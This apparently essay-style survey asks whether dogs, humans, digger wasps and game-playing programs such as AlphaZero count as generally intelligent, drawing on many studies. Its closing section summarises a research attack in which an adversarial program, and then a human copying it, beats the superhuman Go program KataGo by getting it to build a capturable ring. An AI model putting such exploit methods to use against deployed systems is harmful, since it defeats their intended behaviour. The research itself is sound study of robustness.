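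An animal that clearly fails a string-pulling test may still be able to get what it wants. Osthaus and colleagues mention an experiment in which African grey parrots without language training easily solved a string problem, while two that had learned to use some words left the string alone and asked their trainers for the treat. Those two birds failed to show that they understood string, but asking seems a sensible way to get a treat, just as asking a passer-by is a sensible way to find a place in a strange town. Osthaus and colleagues suggest that dogs may have lost some ability to solve such problems because their humans have always done it for them.

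### Does a general factor make a dog general?

Most of these experiments compare average performance in one kind of task. Arden and Adams (2016), in *A general intelligence factor in dogs*, tested whether dogs that do well at one task also do well at others. They gave 68 border collies four versions of a detour task and two choice tasks. According to Scientific American's *Dog Intelligence and What It Can Tell Us about Our Own Intelligence*, in one choice task an experimenter pointed to whichever of two upturned beakers had a treat underneath, and in the other the dog chose between a large and a small dollop of peanut butter. The dogs were Welsh farm dogs with similar backgrounds, but their times on the hardest detour, a maze that ended in a tube, ranged from 3 seconds to nearly 2 minutes.

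Dogs that finished the detours quickly also tended to score well on the choices. The best-fitting statistical model had separate factors for detour time, choice time and choice score, with a more general factor above them. Together these accounted for 68% of the variance in scores, and the general factor alone for 17%. Arden and Adams suggest that the general factor is a canine version of *g*, the common factor behind people's scores on different mental tests, but its 17% share is not large. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* reports that when studies summarise an animal test battery with a single factor, that factor typically accounts for around 40% of the variation.

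Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, point out that Arden and Adams tested a single breed and used only three kinds of task, one of which gave unreliable scores. The 2024 study gave 129 dogs of many breeds and mixtures seven cognitive tasks, including finding food in a box, following a pointing hand and learning to offer new behaviours for a reward.

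The researchers then compared three models of the scores, using 72 dogs that had taken the battery twice. One model had only a general factor, one had only separate abilities for problem-solving and learning, and one had both. The model with both fitted best, with an error of 0.027 on a standard measure of fit, against 0.072 for the general factor alone and 0.124 for the separate abilities alone. Of the original 129 dogs, 59 also took a separate learning test. Those with higher general scores needed fewer trials to learn which of two stimuli brought a reward, and fewer to relearn when the experimenters switched the reward to the other stimulus.

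So there probably is something like *g* in dogs, but that doesn't show that any dog is general. Suppose Rex gets round one fence in 5 seconds and another in 7, Bella takes 20 and 25, and Max takes 60 and 80. Their times on the two fences are almost perfectly correlated, but this only shows that some of them are quicker at fences than others. All three might still fail a task involving string. Like *g* in people, the factor only describes differences within a group, and it could appear among animals that could do the tested tasks and nothing else.

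The factor might not mainly reflect cognition. All of Arden and Adams's tests involved treats, so a greedy dog could have had an advantage in each. Bognár and colleagues found that dogs with higher general scores were also more active and more interested in new objects. Being lively and curious may well help a dog handle unfamiliar places, but that wouldn't show that the dog is better at working things out.

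### Dogs that know the names of their toys

The best evidence for flexible transfer comes from a small number of dogs that learn the names of objects. Most dogs can learn action cues such as "sit", but very few can learn that one word means the rubber duck and another means the rope. Researchers call these dogs "Gifted Word Learners", and some know the names of hundreds of toys.

In a 2025 experiment described by Scientific American, Claudia Fugazza and her colleagues at Eötvös Loránd University tested whether such dogs could extend a word to objects they had never heard it used for. After four weeks of training with toys for pulling and toys for throwing, the owners introduced new toys of various designs. They played with each new toy in one of the two ways for a week without naming it. When the owners then asked for "a pull" or "a throw", the seven dogs that finished the experiment picked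 a correct toy about two-thirds of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

The new toys could look quite unlike the old ones, so a dog couldn't do this just by fetching whatever most resembled a toy it knew. It had to connect the word with what it had done with the new toy during the week. This is a much better result for the agency definition than anything in the string experiments, although the unfamiliar part was fairly small because the dogs already knew the words, the game and the person they were playing with.

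Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2026), in *Dogs with a large vocabulary of object labels learn new labels*, tested whether dogs could learn names by overhearing conversations. According to Vetmeduni's *How dogs learn by overhearing*, ten gifted dogs heard the names of new toys either while their owners played with them or while their owners talked to someone else. They heard each name for a total of eight minutes. Seven of the ten learned the names both ways. On the first test trials, accuracy was 80% for names taught directly and 100% for overheard names.

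The toys were in another room during the test, which made it hard for an owner to give away the answer with a glance. In another experiment, the owner showed the dog a toy, put it out of sight in a bucket and only then named it. Most of the dogs still learned the name. Michigan Public reports that this worked if the dog's favourite person was looking at where the toy was hidden. Sensitivity to people is part of the skill tested here, although it was a possible source of error in the string experiments.

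In *Rapid learning of object names in dogs*, Fugazza, Andics and colleagues (2021) tested two dogs that could learn a toy's name after hearing it four times during play. The same dogs didn't learn names from a task that they could solve by eliminating the toys they already knew.

Gifted dogs, which can learn the names of objects, are also very rare. In *A citizen science model turns anecdotes into evidence*, Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2023) recruited 41 with help from the public, a relatively large sample given that most earlier studies had one or two. In *Word learning dogs (Canis familiaris) provide an animal model*, only seven dogs learned object names, and six of them had a vocabulary before the study began. All seven were border collies, but 18 other border collies showed no sign of learning any names. *Investigating responses to object-labels in the domestic dog (Canis familiaris)*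 notes that randomly chosen dogs don't learn object names even after months of intensive training.

These few dogs don't show what dogs in general can do, just as people who can multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads don't show how good most people are at arithmetic. We also don't know whether the gifted dogs are unusually good at other things. *Word learning dogs* calls their talent an "extremely specific skill", so a dog that can fetch 200 toys by name might still choose the wrong string in a string-pulling test.

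### The same problems for artificial agents

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) adapts tests like these for computer programs. The program controls an agent that has to reach a reward in a simulated world with realistic physics. According to Shevlin and colleagues, the tasks require it to do things like get past obstacles, avoid harmful objects, plan, and keep track of things that have gone out of sight. The collection of tests, called the Animal-AI Testbed, was the basis of a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics.

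The agents could explore a general "playground" beforehand but got no practice on the test tasks. The tester can control unfamiliarity much better than with a dog, because it is possible to check everything that an agent trained only in the playground has encountered. There is also no owner in the room, and no doubt about whether the agent is seeking the reward. The agent still has to discover what the task is, because nobody describes it.

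That control lasts only while the tasks stay secret. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes them as "initially" held out, and once a task is public, a developer can train on it. A program's success at a fence it has practised on would then be as weak as evidence of transfer as a dog's twentieth pull on the same string. Comparing a program's score directly with a dog's would also be risky, because a simulated agent can't smell the food and hasn't been bred for thousands of years to watch people's faces, as dogs have.

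### Which dogs, and which problems?

Lea and Osthaus wanted to know whether dogs are cognitively special. They compared them with other members of the order Carnivora, with other animals that hunt in groups, and with other domestic animals, and concluded that there is "no current case for canine exceptionalism". Dogs are impressive at using human behaviour as a cue, but some other carnivorans do even better. Raccoons seem to solve string problems easily. In an experiment with puzzle boxes, six of eight river otters and all three brown bears got the box open within three trials, and none of the three wolves did. (The experimenters didn't test any dogs.)

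Dogs can still serve as an example of general intelligence despite these results, because an agent can be general without being exceptional. But the results suggest that dogs became the usual example because people know them well. A bear might be a better example for physical problems.

Dogs easily count as agents, and they pursue goals in a fairly strong sense. In an experiment by Osthaus and colleagues, some dogs licked the treat out of the box when the string was short. When it was longer, they used their paws, and two took the wooden block in their mouths and pulled. We would expect an animal that wants the food to change its method while pursuing the same goal. But something closer can distract a dog from what it wants most. In an experiment from the 1930s, a dog sometimes pulled in a biscuit within easy reach when a detour would have led it to meat, which it preferred.

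How well dogs transfer their competence to new situations depends on the problem. They cope well with new routes and quickly pick up what people are doing, but most are poor at problems that depend on how objects are connected. They can also fail when a familiar situation changes slightly, as with the gap in the barrier. Dogs would therefore have a modest amount of general intelligence under a definition that treats it as a matter of degree, but would not qualify under one that requires competence in any unfamiliar environment.

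Even the modest verdict goes a little beyond the evidence, because generality is a property of an individual animal, and these experiments mostly tested different dogs. The guide dogs, the dogs that pulled strings and the dogs that learned the names of toys were different animals. Combining their successes may make dogs look more versatile than any one dog is. Bognár and colleagues' battery comes closest to testing the same dog on many tasks, but it took about an hour, in two rooms, with the owner present.

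The dogs tested are also unusual. Lea and Osthaus point out that most of the world's dogs are "village dogs", which live around people and get by on scraps and handouts, while most experiments use pets and working dogs whose owners provide nearly everything. Village dogs have to find much of their own food, which may make them better or worse at new problems.

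## Humans compared with dogs: a difference of degree or of kind

If the woman from the train stays in the strange town, she can learn its bus routes, its language and perhaps a trade that didn't exist when she was born. Her dog will learn where the food is, which people are friendly and how to get home. Both have some general intelligence under the agency definition, but that doesn't settle whether the woman just has more of it or has something the dog lacks.

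### Flying faster than a falcon

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use two animals to show how many different things humans can learn to do on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book about AI. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in machines they designed.

Humans can build submarines, though our distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. Evolution must therefore have given us a way to learn about things we weren't born understanding. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares judge generality by how much an agent can learn rather than how much it knows. A mouse can learn a maze, but people can learn stranger and more complicated things, and they are better at combining what they learn.

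Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difference between humans and dogs as one of degree. Their rough explanation is that some kinds of learning are easier to reuse than others. Suppose Alice and Beth have both moved to a new town. Alice memorises the way to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can drive to places she has never visited, and she would have a head start in designing the streets of another town. Dogs seem to do some of what Beth does, as the guide dogs' detours suggest, which fits a difference of degree, though they reuse what they learn less widely than humans do.

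A difference of degree can still be enormous. *General intelligence*, an article that takes a similar view, accepts that humans are not perfectly general. Humans worked out how to launch space probes, but they can't in practice recover a message from the scrambled code produced by a strong cryptographic hash. The article calls it a fallacy to conclude from such limits that humans' ability to learn many more subjects than chimpanzees is unremarkable.

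One weakness of the falcon example is that nobody has ever built a submarine from scratch alone. People outdid the whale only after centuries of work that other people had recorded. Generality is a property of an individual, so a fair comparison would be between the dog and one person, and it isn't obvious how much of that recorded knowledge the person may use.

### A line that only humans have crossed

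Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argues that general intelligence is a yes-or-no property, which humans have and other animals lack. Ruthenis begins with an analogy to Turing-completeness. A system for manipulating data is Turing-complete if, with enough memory and time, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. A system that falls just short of this cannot do some of those computations, however much memory and time it has, so at least one important ability has a sharp boundary.

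Ruthenis thinks human thought has crossed a boundary of this kind. People can form a concept of any mathematical object. They can also think of many small things as one large thing, such as a series of chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market. The large thing follows different rules from its parts, and people can learn those rules too. If mathematics can describe everything in the universe, people could in principle understand all of it, although they may need pen and paper to keep track.

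In the discussion below the essay, Ruthenis describes someone who has forgotten everything about noughts and crosses, hears the rules again, and has an hour to think before playing a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects this person to win easily, having worked out from the rules alone that taking the centre square is a good move. An animal, on this view, has to learn by experience. It eats a new fruit and learns at the same time what the fruit is and whether it is good.

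Ruthenis holds that every step of general reasoning aims at some outcome, although that outcome can change from moment to moment. Reasoning without an objective would be like running a search with no query. If Ruthenis is right, this supports the claim that general intelligence requires pursuing goals.

The analogy with Turing-completeness supports Ruthenis less than it appears to. A commenter on the essay points out that the threshold is extremely low, since even a computer with a single kind of instruction can be Turing-complete. Beyond that threshold, most improvements come from more memory and better programs. If minds are similar, dogs may have passed the equivalent threshold long ago, in which case it would not separate them from us.

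The same commenter suggests that other animals use much the same procedures for learning and planning as people, but with poorer content. Animals remember what has happened to them, pursue goals and try different strategies. Humans also have language, which has allowed them to accumulate useful concepts and pass them on. On this account the noughts-and-crosses example is inconclusive, because nobody can explain the rules to a dog. The dog may be unable to plan from rules, or it may just lack the language to understand them.

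Ruthenis replies that language and culture would be useless to a mind that couldn't plan with the new concepts they brought, and that if other animals could plan this way, we should see sophisticated cultures in many more species. This is a reasonable argument that something had to change in our ancestors before sophisticated culture could develop. But the change could have been small. A better memory or a longer childhood, for example, could have made each generation slightly better at learning from the last.

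The threshold would also be hard to detect. Ruthenis allows that a system could have general intelligence but rarely use it, and so look from the outside like a collection of ready-made skills. When the commenter suggested that many animals might have the same algorithm as humans, Ruthenis agreed that this was possible. A dog's failure with crossed strings therefore can't show which side of the threshold the dog is on, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a behavioural definition.

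### Why evolve a general ability to learn?

If culture explains much of the gap, it may also help explain why animals evolved a broad ability to learn despite its drawbacks. Brains use a lot of energy, and an animal that has to learn which snakes are dangerous may die in the process, while one born afraid of them avoids that risk.

In *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence and found that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with a general factor like *g*, though they thought researchers still needed to check what it meant. They favored the cultural intelligence hypothesis, the idea that young animals can learn skills from their elders with less effort than by trial and error, so a good general ability to learn is more useful to animals that grow up among skilled adults.

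The hypothesis suggests that the difference between humans and other animals is one of degree, because many species learn from one another to some extent. Some dogs can even learn the name of a toy by overhearing people talk about it. But it isn't clear exactly what the hypothesis explains. In *Domains of generality*, Buskell (2017) objects that Burkart and colleagues describe general intelligence in several ways that aren't equivalent, and that nobody can assess their proposal until they clarify the concept.

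According to another commentary on the review, most theories of this kind neglect the rest of the body. What an animal can learn depends partly on what its limbs and senses allow it to try. Dogs have no hands, so they get less practice with string than monkeys do.

### General but not very clever

A writer on the forum LessWrong argues that both the degree view and the threshold view confuse intelligence with generality. In this writer's opinion, someone with a PhD is more intelligent than a child but no more general, and humans are much more intelligent than chimpanzees but hardly more general. Almost every animal has to find food, stay safe and reproduce in the physical world, in real time, while predicting what it will sense next and learning from its mistakes. It is hard to think of a broader task. The writer adds that a mouse's brain seems to work much like a human's and is mainly smaller.

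An agent can face many kinds of problem without being able to solve them. Another forum user gave the example of a chicken, which would probably do worse with a Rubik's cube than a robot that twisted it at random. The original writer later accepted that it was implausible for intelligence and generality to be perfectly independent, and that culture might have taken humans to a higher level of generality.

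The idea is more promising if generality means solving every kind of problem up to some level of difficulty, which might be quite low. A dog could then be as general as a person while being much less capable.

### Measuring capability and generality separately

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, turn this idea into a measure. They start by giving each problem a difficulty, h. In a memory test, for instance, h might be the number of things to remember. They then plot ψ(h), the proportion of problems of difficulty h that the agent solves. Capability is the area under this curve:

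Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Generality depends on where the area lies. A perfectly general agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, so its curve is a single step down. To see how far an agent departs from this, the researchers calculate a second quantity in which harder successes count for more:

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

They combine the two into a quantity called spread:

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

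Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. For a perfect step, 2M equals Ψ², so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. A normalised version runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0 when an agent's success doesn't depend on difficulty.

In an invented example, three agents face problems with difficulties from 0 to 6. The steady agent solves everything up to difficulty 3 and nothing harder. The patchy agent solves half the problems at every difficulty. The upside-down agent fails everything up to difficulty 3 and solves everything harder. For the patchy agent, Ψ = 0.5 × 6 = 3 and M = 0.5 × 6²/2 = 9, so S = √(18 − 9) = 3.

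| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Patchy | 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Upside-down | 3 | 4.24 | 0.24 | −1 |

All three have the same capability, and only the steady agent is fully general. A tester can establish this without listing the kinds of problem. Suppose half the problems at each difficulty involve fences and half involve strings. A dog that gets round every fence but fails with every string is a patchy agent, and so is a dog that succeeds half the time with both. The measure can therefore show that an agent's abilities are uneven, but not which kinds of problem it fails at.

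Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied it to several sets of results:

| Test | Subjects | Mean normalised generality |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 |
| Continuing or completing letter series | 48 people and 12 programs | 0.41 |
| Recognising distorted images | People, macaques and neural networks | 0.54 |
| Remembering scents | 10 rats | 0.28 |
| Physical problems | Orangutans | 0.74 |
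| Primate Cognition Test Battery | People, chimpanzees and orangutans | 0.91 |

For the first four figures, the researchers based difficulty on features of the problems. For the last two, they based it on how well the subjects or a reference group had done, so success falls as difficulty rises almost by definition. Those two figures therefore don't show that apes are more general than people.

The letter series give the clearest contrast between people and machines. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series based on these progressions but failed simple ones that followed other patterns. With the distorted images, people had the highest capability and generality. People and macaques did reliably well on the easiest images, but none of the six neural networks did.

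The rats had to pick out a new scent from those they had already smelled, up to a total of 72. The number of scents made little difference to most of the rats, so their generality was low. Researchers had assumed that a rat would do well until its memory was full and then fail.

About 13% of the people who tried the mazes had negative generality, meaning that they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. On another test, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general. Overall, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of 2021.

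The results support the LessWrong writer's view that capability and generality can vary independently. Among people doing mazes, the correlation between the two was only 0.03. But the results fall far short of showing that dogs are as general as humans. None of the subjects were dogs, and most of the tests each covered one kind of problem, so they measured generality only within mazes or within letter series.

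Comparing the woman with her dog would need one scale of difficulty for scents, fences and timetables, but following a scent is easy for the dog and nearly impossible for her. The choice of scale can change the result even for a single task. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that classify iris flowers, the more capable programs tended to be less general on one scale (correlation of −0.32) and slightly more general on another (0.11). Choosing a scale of difficulty is therefore a bit like choosing the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula.

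Like that formula, the measure doesn't account for novelty. An agent that had practised every problem up to difficulty 3 would count as perfectly general.

### Chess lessons and mathematics

Human learning is surprisingly narrow in one respect. Practice at one task often improves performance on similar tasks, which psychologists call near transfer, but it rarely improves performance on tasks that have little in common with the original, which they call far transfer.

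Some schools have taught chess in the hope that it would help with other subjects. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet found that pupils who had learned chess were ahead of other pupils by 0.38 standard deviations in mathematics, enough to take an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 65th, and by 0.25 in reading. But none of the studies both assigned pupils at random and included a second comparison group doing some other new activity, so the pupils may have improved because they were excited about doing something different.

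In 2019 Sala, Gobet and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses of working-memory exercises, video games, music, chess and other kinds of training. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks. But after the researchers allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average effect on abilities unlike those trained was zero.

This is strong evidence against one route to general intelligence, in which practice at a demanding task strengthens the mind as a whole. It isn't much evidence against human generality in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because these studies measure how much learning one subject helps with another, rather than how many subjects a person can learn. A girl who learns chess may get no better at algebra, but she can still learn algebra, Portuguese and plumbing.

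The agency definition requires transfer, so it faces some difficulty if little of what people learn carries over to distant tasks. In that case, much of their competence in unfamiliar places must come from a built-in ability to learn quickly, along with a few skills, such as reading, that are useful almost everywhere. Someone who learns quickly may still be quite bad at a new task on the first day.

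### Is Magnus Carlsen any good at chess?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) deny that humans are general at all. They argue that people first call human abilities "general" because humans have them, and then use humans as the model of generality. We don't realise how many blind spots we have because we don't notice them.

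Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever, as their main example. They say he is good at chess for a human but not objectively good, because it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. They also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is easier than walking for computers but harder for people. They explain that walking mattered to our ancestors' survival and chess didn't. Other animals also have abilities that we lack, such as echolocation.

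The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, had already made the case on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that humans "suck" at chess because they don't have enough memory to search through possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in public that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but he says the brain is an approximate Turing machine, whose architecture could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also finds it more remarkable that humans invented chess, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, than that they play it imperfectly.

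Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. But this would be true of any agent. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and there are about 10^308 ways to assign a yes or no to every combination. Almost all of these assignments have no pattern, so an agent could only get them right by memorising 1,024 separate answers. Being unable to learn most of them is a poor reason to call humans specialised.

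Hassabis's theoretical point has a similar problem. With unlimited time and memory, a very simple computer could also calculate anything computable, so that ability can't be what makes humans unusually general.

Chess and echolocation are better examples, because they involve problems that have patterns and that other systems can solve. How much they count against humans depends partly on whether tools count as part of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares credit humans with diving deeper than whales, although humans do it in submarines. By that standard humans are also superb at chess, because they can build a chess program and play the moves it recommends. Goldfeder and colleagues count only what Carlsen can do unaided. Either standard is reasonable, but it is inconsistent to credit humans with what they do using submarines and not with what they do using chess programs.

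Goldfeder and colleagues do say that people are extremely good at adapting, within the range of tasks they evolved to handle. That range would have to be very wide to include calculus and writing chess programs. They want AI research to aim for adaptability, which includes how quickly a system learns new tasks, instead of generality. LeCun has since said that real intelligence appears when someone solves new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. His view is close to the agency definition's requirement of competence in unfamiliar environments. So the disagreement is partly about whether an ability with so many gaps should be called "general".

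### Is there a single scale?

Another possibility is that humans and dogs don't belong on one scale. According to an essay in The New Atlantis, dogs respond to people's gestures and tone of voice in ways that chimpanzees can't, while crows are far better than dogs at using tools. The essay calls the question of which of the three is most intelligent "not really a meaningful question".

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue for this more systematically. To give an animal or machine a single score for general intelligence, someone would have to divide all possible tasks into types, decide how much each type matters, and choose a way to combine the results. One model built this way might give a score of 3.56. Another, about equally plausible, would give a very different score, and there would be no good reason to prefer either model.

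The comparison depends heavily on choices such as whether to count vision as part of general intelligence. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, and dogs can do it too. Counting vision gives the dog credit for much of what the woman does all day, but excluding it leaves a large part of human thinking out of the score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no reason to expect vision and verbal puzzles to belong to one underlying ability.

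They also object to using humans as the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so they could serve as the standard instead. Measured against dolphins, humans would do badly in the sea. Octopuses are harder to judge because their lives are so different from ours that we struggle to understand their goals. This matters for the agency definition because an observer who doesn't know what an octopus is trying to do can't tell whether it has succeeded.

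This is a good argument against precise scores, but it doesn't rule out every comparison. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Dogs are a closer case, but a measure that put the dog ahead of the woman would have to give a great deal of weight to smell and the few other things dogs do better, and very little to the thousands of things she could learn and the dog couldn't.

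Without a single scale, nobody can say how many times more general the woman is than her dog. The lack of a scale doesn't support the threshold view either, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no sharp break between narrow and general intelligence. On their account, every agent is narrow in some ways and general in others, and the woman differs from her dog in a very large number of separate ways, most of which favour her and a few of which favour the dog.

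## Skilled specialists: the digger wasp and game-playing programs

The transfer clause is meant to exclude narrow systems, however skilled they are. Philosophers usually illustrate such systems with an insect, nearly always a digger wasp, while computer scientists usually use programs that play board games.

### The wasp and the cricket

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it home as food for her young. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. In the story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside. She brings it back to the entrance and goes inside again. She repeats this each time the experimenter moves the cricket, and once did so forty times.

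The engineer Dean Wooldridge told this story in a 1963 book about the brain. Hofstadter called it one of his favourite passages and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. Dennett used the story repeatedly over thirty years. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, went back to the original observations and found them much less tidy than the retellings.

The forty repetitions come from the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported them in 1879. Fabre also tried the trick on another colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. Wooldridge probably took the story from a popular biology book of 1931. The same paragraph of that book describes an American wasp that also stopped repeating the routine, but Wooldridge left her out. He left out Fabre's name too, which made the story harder to check.

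Keijzer also collected later versions of the test by the entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham and by three other biologists, Baerends, Teschner and Brockmann:

| Experimenter | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Several colonies of one *Sphex* species | Some never changed their routine, others did after two or three trials |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | One American *Sphex* | Changed after four to seven repetitions |
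| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Changed after up to 20 repetitions |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Changed after three or four at most |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 American *Sphex* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 broke the loop, 5 gave up looking for the prey and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

Some wasps get stuck, but many don't. Getting stuck isn't a good reason to exclude the wasp unless we would also exclude dogs. When experimenters moved the gap in a barrier, 29 of 30 dogs ran to where it used to be.

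The repeated visit may also be useful. Some wasps use it to turn round so they can pull the prey in backwards. Brockmann thought it helped prevent prey from getting stuck in the tunnel. The wasp may also look inside to check for parasites. Rosenheim (2021) found in *A solitary ground-nesting wasp truncates its parental investment* that a related wasp brings less food to a nest when she detects parasites.

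The moved cricket may not even be an unfamiliar problem. Brockmann listed six natural reasons why prey might be missing when the wasp comes out, and on sandy slopes caterpillars often slide away by themselves. Evolution may have prepared wasps for this, in which case we can learn little about transfer from either the wasps that repeat themselves or the wasps that stop.

One of Teschner's wasps provides better evidence. She had dug her burrow on a steep slope, and six times she failed to grab her caterpillar quickly enough after turning round. On the seventh attempt she grabbed it by the middle, dragged it above the entrance and braked it with her legs while she turned. This looks like a new solution, although the evidence is limited to one wasp and one problem.

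Digger wasps are also cleverer at their own work than the story suggests. Baerends found that a wasp with several nests inspects each one, remembers how many caterpillars are left and how big the larva is, and brings the right amount of food later that day or the next. Under the agency definition, these abilities can count toward the wasp's intelligence, but she is still mostly a narrow system because they all concern nests and prey.

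### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

Deep Blue is a much clearer case. Chess programs of its type have two main parts, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). One scores a position by adding up weighted features such as piece value, pawn structure and king safety. Human experts choose the features and tune many of the weights. The other searches through possible moves and replies, skipping any line that is provably worse than one already found. Most of the knowledge in such a program is about chess, so adapting it to another game would take people a lot of work.

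AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, had to learn its own chess. It has a neural network that takes a position and produces a probability for each move, written **p**, and a prediction of the result, written v, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. The network starts with random settings, and AlphaZero plays against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, using the network to decide which lines to examine, and arrives at its own set of move probabilities, **π**. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network to reduce

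(z − v)² − **π** · log **p**

plus a small penalty for large weights. The first term makes the network better at predicting results, and the second makes it prefer the moves that the search preferred. A better network then makes the next search better.

Silver and colleagues used this procedure to train AlphaZero in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with almost the same settings each time. It overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo in under two. During training, 5,000 specialised processors generated the practice games. In 100-game matches after training, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28–0 with 72 draws, Elmo 90–8 with two draws, and an earlier DeepMind Go program 60–40.

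But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each of the three games, and each copy excelled only at its own. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

### The player or the procedure?

Whether AlphaZero is general depends on what we mean by "AlphaZero". The trained chess player is clearly narrow, like the specialist in the worked example of Legg and Hutter's formula.

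AlphaZero's training procedure looks much more general, because it mastered three games without any advice on how to play them. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write on If Anyone Builds It that the algorithms behind AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, were more general than Deep Blue because the same algorithms could also learn chess and Atari video games, although they still couldn't fetch milk from the store.

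Giving the procedure credit under the agency definition raises two difficulties. The first is that nothing AlphaZero learned about chess helped it with shogi, since each copy started again from random play. Only the method carried over, and DeepMind had originally built that for Go. This counts because the definition allows transfer of something built in, but it is a different achievement from applying earlier learning in a new environment.

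The other difficulty is that a procedure is like a recipe, not an agent. We could treat one training run as an agent, because it makes moves, observes the results and improves, but each run learns only one game. A system that dealt with all three games would have to include the researchers, who supplied the rules, chose how to represent each board and removed a step that relied on Go's symmetry. That larger system is very general, but its generality depends partly on the people in it.

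The same question arises for the wasp. Evolution produced her routine, as well as falcons, whales, dogs and humans. If we judge procedures by the variety of competent things they produce, evolution is far more general than AlphaZero's training. But evolution doesn't choose actions to reach an outcome, so on an ordinary reading it isn't an agent and has no goals. It also doesn't help an individual wasp with a new problem, because any improvement comes generations later.

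Humans are also products of evolution, but each human has her own learning procedure. The woman who arrives in a strange town can use what she already knows and learn more while she is there. It is probably most sensible to judge a system as it arrives in the new environment, including any learning procedure it brings. A finished chess player would then fail the transfer clause. A machine that brought AlphaZero's training procedure would do better, at least where somebody could tell it the rules and let it practise against itself. In a strange town, a newcomer usually isn't told the rules and can't practise a million times before acting.

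### How to beat a superhuman Go program

So far "unfamiliar" has meant a different game or town, but experiments with Go suggest that an agent can also face unfamiliar situations within the game it was trained on.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo is a freely available program that learned by playing itself, much as AlphaZero did, and it is far stronger than any human in normal play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes another program trained purely to beat KataGo. This attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how the copy would respond in any position. It learned to win 97% of its games, using about 14% of the computing that went into KataGo's training.

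The attacker plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. It defeats KataGo by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often the estimate falls only one move before the capture.

People can copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a head start with which a human professional would normally be almost certain to beat anyone. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* describes Pelrine as a strong amateur and reports 14 wins in 15 games. Other players have since used the same kind of attack against several other leading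 programs.

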